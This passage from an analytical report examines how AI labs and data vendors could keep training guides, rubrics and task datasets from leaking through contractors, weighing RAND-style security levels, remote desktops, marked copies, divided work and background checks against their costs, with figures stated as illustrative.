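Hovde is more cautious than Dagher on sales. She writes that much of the trade lies outside the authority of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, though some datasets might contain technology it already controls, and she asks the bureau to study whether new controls are necessary. She considers ceding the world market to competitors equally dangerous. She also worries that foreign companies could know more about American models than Americans know about theirs. But sales to China give Americans information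 about Chinese models. American vendors learned from Tencent's shopping list which abilities Tencent wanted to improve, and a ban would end that source of information.

### What contractors' silence is worth

A competitor that wants 10,000 good coding tasks could try to collect them from contractors, who would have to break their agreements. It could also buy them from a vendor for perhaps $10 million, with support and the right to complain about faulty tasks. Where a vendor will sell to a rival, contractors' silence does little to keep ordinary tasks from that rival, because it has no reason to ask the contractors.

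Contractors' silence matters more for information the vendor does not sell to other labs: tasks under an exclusive contract, a client's project guide, and the fact that a particular lab ordered organic chemistry tasks this month. But the vendor's project leads know more of this than the contractors do and are more likely to work for a rival next. Restricting their moves to rivals may therefore protect a lab better than warning 10,000 contractors again.

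Exclusivity can stop a vendor from reselling an environment, but the team that built it will still build the next one faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first environment takes twelve weeks and a similar one for a competitor takes six. The competitor can catch up in half the time because the first lab paid for the team to learn from its mistakes, even if no files from the original project are shared.

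## Lab security standards applied to contractors: dividing the work and limiting access

A lab can limit what contractors take to their next client by limiting what they learn. Researchers and labs have written several security standards that describe how to do this, but mostly to guard against the theft of a finished model. The standards need adapting before they fit contractors such as a doctor who writes rubrics at home.

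### What the standards protect

The best-known scale for lab security has five levels and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the think tank RAND. A company at the lowest level can stop an amateur, while one at the highest, SL5, could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service. Weights are files, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and off laptops.

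Two documents build on that scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into 43 controls for labs to meet by 2028 or 2029, starting with the buildings, hardware and staffing that take years to prepare. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's levels from weights to methods, including post-training methods. Its definition of methods covers know-how in people's heads as well as on paper, so it would include both a project guide and the skill of applying it. The definition leaves out raw datasets, which probably excludes a stolen database of finished tasks. The paper lists contractors among the vendors through whom methods can leak.

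The labs' own commitments are narrower. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy's ASL-3 standard is meant to prevent misuse of models and theft of their weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that version 3.0, from February 2026, extends security to insider threats. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's risk report that month still placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. The same paper cites OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. It also cites Google DeepMind's, which describes protections for internal uses where a model might undermine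 human control.

These frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and a leaked guide that helps a rival's chatbot write better legal memos would cause only a commercial loss. So a lab could probably keep its commitments while thousands of contractors read its guides at home.

Delaney and colleagues define insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access to a lab's internal models. A contractor who tests tasks on an unreleased model would presumably count, but one who only writes rubrics would not. Delaney and colleagues want labs to report roughly how many people have each kind of access. This would show for the first time how many contractors see unreleased models, but they recommend that labs send the figures to regulators in confidence. They are concerned about misuse, stolen weights and sabotage, including poisoned training environments, but not about leaked training methods.

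Gekker and colleagues go furthest, proposing government-style vetting for employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, private code or new techniques. Read literally, "training data" would require vetting for almost every task writer.

### A task writer on RAND's scale

RAND matches each level to an attacker with a certain budget and staff, and the levels are cumulative. The last column applies some of the levels' requirements to a contractor.

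| Level | Attacker | What a contractor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Sign an NDA that covers methods |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Use an encrypted device and see only what the work requires |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Pass screening and use a company computer with limits on copying and screenshots |
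| 4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Work from an approved fixed location with individually marked documents |
| 5 | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Hold a clearance or equivalent and work only on secure premises |

Most of the projects in the earlier cases would fail to meet level 3 because of the contractors' computers alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out personal devices for sensitive AI research at that level, even when the person connects through a remote desktop. Mercor's advertisement for generalists, for example, required applicants to use their own Macs.

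If laptops cost $1,000 each, a price chosen only for illustration, supplying the 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 would have cost $30 million, about what it now pays contractors in a week. Mercor could lower the cost over time by reusing the laptops, but on a short project, a laptop might arrive after the work had ended.

Level 3 may also be stricter than necessary for a task writer. RAND's example of an insider at that level is a senior member of the research team, who has access to far more than someone with one guide and 20 tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

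The security levels are based on expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part in a workshop in May 2025, half of them in writing, and rated how feasible each attack was and how well each defence would work. They largely agreed about the two lowest levels. For the higher levels, they agreed that the controls were strong and expensive but not on whether the benefit justified the cost. The ratings can't settle that disagreement because they don't measure how many leaks the controls prevent.

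### Access to one task at a time

A vendor can give contractors access only to the tasks they are working on and end that access once they submit each one. This keeps contractors from browsing the whole collection of tasks, but it doesn't protect the guide.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what AI security can learn from the vetting and monitoring of staff, explains that employees often keep their old access when they change roles. Contractors change projects every few weeks, so old permissions could build up faster at a vendor. Software can prevent this by giving every permission an end date, which RAND recommends for administrators at level 3.

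The main drawback of limiting access is that writers can't learn from other people's tasks, though a few worked examples in the guide can make up for some of that. The best evidence that limiting access has an effect comes from the company in Material Security's data that had locked down its source code, but it is easier to predict which files a programmer will need than which examples will help a task writer.

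### Locked remote desktops

With a remote desktop, the files stay on the vendor's server and the contractor's computer shows only a picture of them. The vendor can block downloads, printing and the clipboard. It can also stop contractors from pasting a task into a chatbot in another window, and it doesn't have to record everything else on their screens to do so.

A contractor using a remote desktop can still photograph the screen with a phone. Photographing a ten-page guide takes about a minute. Photographing 300 tasks of five pages each, at five seconds a page, takes about two hours, and the contractor would then have to rebuild any spreadsheets from the pictures. Remote desktops therefore protect tasks much better than they protect the rules in a guide.

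Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in offices at 46 companies, sponsored by 3M, which sells privacy filters for screens. In 91% of attempts, testers posing as intruders obtained sensitive information just by looking around. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. A contractor's home has fewer passers-by than an office, but the vendor cannot see who else is in the room.

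Remote desktops also slow work when the connection is poor, and simulated workplaces with video or heavy software may run badly on them. None of the sources on Mercor, Scale or their competitors gives the number of leaks before and after a company started using remote desktops.

### Splitting the work and hiding the model

A vendor can also have one group write the tasks and another write the rubrics. The task writers need only a short brief, such as "write a realistic case from your own practice", so the full guide goes to fewer people. This is one of the few measures that protect the rules.

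Mercor already divides some client work in a similar way, with one team making a company's documents and another writing the questions, though it may do so for quality or speed rather than secrecy. Any secrecy benefit disappears if the same people join both teams, as they easily could when short of work. At level 5, RAND would bar people from belonging to two of the most sensitive groups at once and might impose a waiting period before they move between them. Under those rules, a vendor with 400 suitable chemists would soon run out of people.

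Codenames hide the client only until writers can identify it from the task material. Hiding the model is harder, since writers can often recognise a chatbot by its style or ask it who made it. The vendor could show writers only whether the model passed a task, but then they would not learn why it failed.

Another option is to test tasks on a public model, as Mercor did for APEX-Agents. This reveals nothing about the lab's unreleased model, but the tasks may be too easy for it. If the unreleased model reliably solves 40 of every 100 tasks that the public model fails, only 60 are useful. At $1,000 per task, the lab then pays about $1,670 for each useful one. Hiding the unreleased model mainly protects the lab's priorities and its list of the model's weaknesses, which are most valuable just before a release.

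### Marked copies

A vendor that cannot stop people from sharing the guide can give each person a slightly different copy. Writing two versions of each of nine sentences allows 512 combinations, enough to give everyone on a 500-person project a unique guide. If the whole guide appears online, the vendor can look up whose copy it was.

A short quotation narrows the search less. An extract containing three of the nine sentences would leave about 60 suspects, still far fewer than the 500 in the earlier example of a reporter quoting an unmarked guide.

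A leaker who rewrites the text removes marks that depend on wording. Marks in the content are more durable. For example, one copy might illustrate a rule with a patient aged 61 and another with a patient aged 64. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call deliberate variations "canary traps" and suggest slightly altering training recipes or settings. In a grading guide, reviewers given different thresholds would score the same answer differently, so the marks belong in the examples. Two contractors who compare their copies can also find the differences and combine the copies into a version that identifies neither of them.

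RAND places marked copies at level 4, alongside shielded rooms and exit searches, but a vendor can use them without adopting the rest of level 4. A short program can produce 500 versions, and contractors would work exactly as before. Marking copies does not prevent a leak, though it could deter one if people know about it. It also doesn't identify someone using a rented account, because the mark leads only to the account's owner. There is no known public case of a lab or vendor using a marked copy to catch a task writer.

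### Background checks, and when insiders turn

A commercial background check usually covers criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues propose vetting closer to a government clearance, which also covers debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use. The experts they consulted ranked such vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a security company that could gain from some of the paper's other recommendations. This one benefits Irregular less directly, because its main business is testing and assessment.

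If a background investigation cost $5,000 per person, a figure invented for illustration, investigating Mercor's 30,000 hires would have cost $150 million. Investigating only 300 project leads would cost $1.5 million and cover the people who know the most. Nationality is also a problem for clearances, because RAND's level 5 limits the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, and about 6,000 of Mercor's hires in 2025 were outside the United States. Even contractors in the United States may object to the process. A copywriter who earns $45 an hour may not want to discuss their debts with an investigator for two days' work.

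Checks before hiring would miss many insider threats. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became a threat only after they joined. This suggests that organisations should put more effort into how they treat and monitor people once they are inside.

The finding may not carry over to task writers. Organisations that study insiders tend to screen their staff, so they may have turned away many people who meant harm from the start. Skilled infiltrators are also the least likely to be among the known cases. Task-writing projects have weaker screening, and there is a market in rented accounts, which should raise the share of writers who arrive under false pretences. Someone who stays for two days also has little time to grow disloyal.

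The research on grievances fits contractors better. Grievances are a familiar motive for leaks, and vendors create them when they cancel a project overnight and offer the same work for less pay, as Mercor did with Project Nova. Paying people for a few days after a sudden cancellation might prevent more leaks than another check at sign-up, though nobody has tested this. Employers also rely on colleagues to notice and report odd behaviour, which is hard for contractors who have never met and know each other only as names in Slack.

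Martin and Mercer call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" even for ordinary employees. They add that the ethical values of the gig workers who tune AI models are largely unknown. Both points are reasons to distrust any precise claim about how much background checks reduce leaks.

Training may be a cheaper way to prevent careless disclosure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret through seemingly friendly professional talk. A recruiter for another vendor could do this by asking a job applicant how their last project handled hedged answers. An applicant who wants the job has a strong reason to answer fully. Half an hour of training could teach contractors to recognise such questions, and it would help most with contractors who are honest.

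### Employing experts directly

A lab can avoid many of these difficulties by hiring experts as employees. It can give them company computers, let them see the model, and keep the guide from vendors. It can also forbid them to work for a rival at the same time, which vendors hesitate to ask of independent contractors.

Whether employing experts directly costs more than contracting depends on whether each speciality has enough steady work. If a lab needs 20,000 hours of medical work a year, contractors at $200 an hour would cost $4 million before the vendor's margin. If a staff doctor costs $300,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, the lab needs 13 of them, for $3.9 million. But if the hours are spread evenly over 40 specialities, it needs at least one doctor in each, for $12 million, and they would be busy less than a third of the time. Direct employment makes sense for general medicine or software.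 For a rare speciality, where a rival may learn the most from a leak, the lab will probably still need a contractor.

Epoch AI was told that labs were bringing the building of environments in-house, not that they were hiring doctors, so this is only weak evidence that labs employ experts this way. Employees also learn more than contractors do, and in California they are free to join a competitor when they leave. Employment doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

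### A medical project, open and divided

The following example combines several of these measures, with invented figures. A lab orders 1,000 medical tasks at $1,000 each, and the vendor hires 100 doctors. Each task consists of a patient's records, a question and a rubric.

In the open version, all 100 doctors have the guide, see the model's answers and can search one another's tasks. In the divided version, 60 doctors write cases from a one-page brief. Another 25 write the rubrics, with access to the guide but not the model. Ten testers run the model and grade its answers with the finished rubrics, and five editors see everything. As in the earlier calculation, each person with the guide has a 1 in 500 chance of passing it on.

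| | Open | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| People with the guide | 100 | 30 |
| People who see the model's answers | 100 | 15 |
| Tasks that one person can open, apart from editors | 1,000 | 17 to 100 |
| Chance that the guide leaks | 18% | 6% |

Dividing the work improves secrecy but also introduces errors. In one case, a woman with arthritis asks what she can take for the pain. Her records show poor kidney function and a prescription for lithium, each of which makes ibuprofen risky. The case writer included the lithium as the main test. The rubric writer, who cannot consult the case writer, notices the poor kidney function and gives points only for that, so a model that spots the lithium earns nothing for it.

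The case writer has not read the guide either, so does not know that a rubric may require only what the question asks for. If the question should have asked for the reasons behind the advice but did not, nobody notices until the rubric writer finds that the rubric cannot require them.

A rubric writer who couldn't see the model's answers would also miss scattergunning, such as a list of five painkillers of which only one is suitable. The testers would see it, but the rubric writers are the ones who need to know about it.

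Because the case writers cannot see each other's work, they will repeat it. If they choose at random from 2,000 plausible ideas, 1,000 cases will contain only about 787 different ones, so the lab pays roughly $213,000 for repeats. The true cost would be higher because doctors tend to think of the same classic cases.

If 10% of tasks in the open version have a flaw before review, compared with 25% in the divided version, and review catches four in five flaws, the divided version leaves 50 faulty tasks instead of 20. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, the extra 30 waste $72,000. Repairing the additional flaws that reviewers catch, at $200 each, adds $24,000. Including the repeats, dividing the work costs about $309,000, nearly a third of the original budget. This total excludes any harm caused if the model learns bad medical advice from a faulty rubric.

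For $309,000, the lab lowers the chance of losing the guide by about 12 percentage points. On money alone, that is worthwhile only if a leak would cost the lab more than about $2.5 million. A shared list of case titles would prevent most of the repeated cases and lower that threshold to about $780,000. But it would also show every doctor which subjects the lab had ordered, so the lab would have to decide whether it is more important to protect its guide or its priorities.

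Editors could pass on the lessons without sharing the answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. With no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into Slack. At level 2, a team leader sends her a summary instead, and at level 3 the system also logs the transfer and flags it as unusual. A summary is enough because Dr. Chen needs to know the recipe's effect, not its contents.

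For a rubric writer, however, the most useful summary an editor could send would itself contain the know-how. It would be something like "the model lists several drugs, so give the point only if it settles on one." Leaving that sentence out makes the rubrics worse, but sending it reveals the know-how to 25 more people.

### Whether know-how that ages fast is worth guarding

Some of what these controls protect, such as a list of a model's current failures, will soon be worthless, and rivals may discover grading tricks on their own. Heavy controls are also certain to delay the lab's work, while a leak may never happen.

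The two can be compared in weeks. Let *L* be the number of weeks of advantage that a leak would destroy, *p* the reduction in the chance of a leak, and *d* the delay that the controls cause. On this measure the controls are worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* > *d*

In the medical project, *p* is about 0.12. If dividing the work delays the tasks by two weeks, it is worthwhile only when the advantage would have lasted more than about 16 weeks. A list of the model's current mistakes is unlikely to stay useful that long. For a grading method that stays useful for a year, dividing the work preserves an expected six weeks or so of advantage, three times the delay.

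Defenders of strict controls can point out that methods accumulate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Many of the new methods from that period added to older ones instead of replacing them. If a rival had learned how to train models on human preferences before researchers published the technique, it could have improved every model it built afterwards.

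A leak may also be ongoing. A guide that a contractor copies once will go out of date, but a rival with someone on the project gets each new version as it appears, so frequent changes to the guide offer no protection. This is a stronger reason to check who is on the project and remove people promptly than to keep honest writers from seeing one another's work.

A lab could also lift a restriction once the advantage it protects has run out. For example, it could hide an unreleased model's answers from most writers until the day the model launches, when any competitor can start collecting its mistakes. Writers on the next project could then learn from thousands of real failures, with almost no loss of secrecy.
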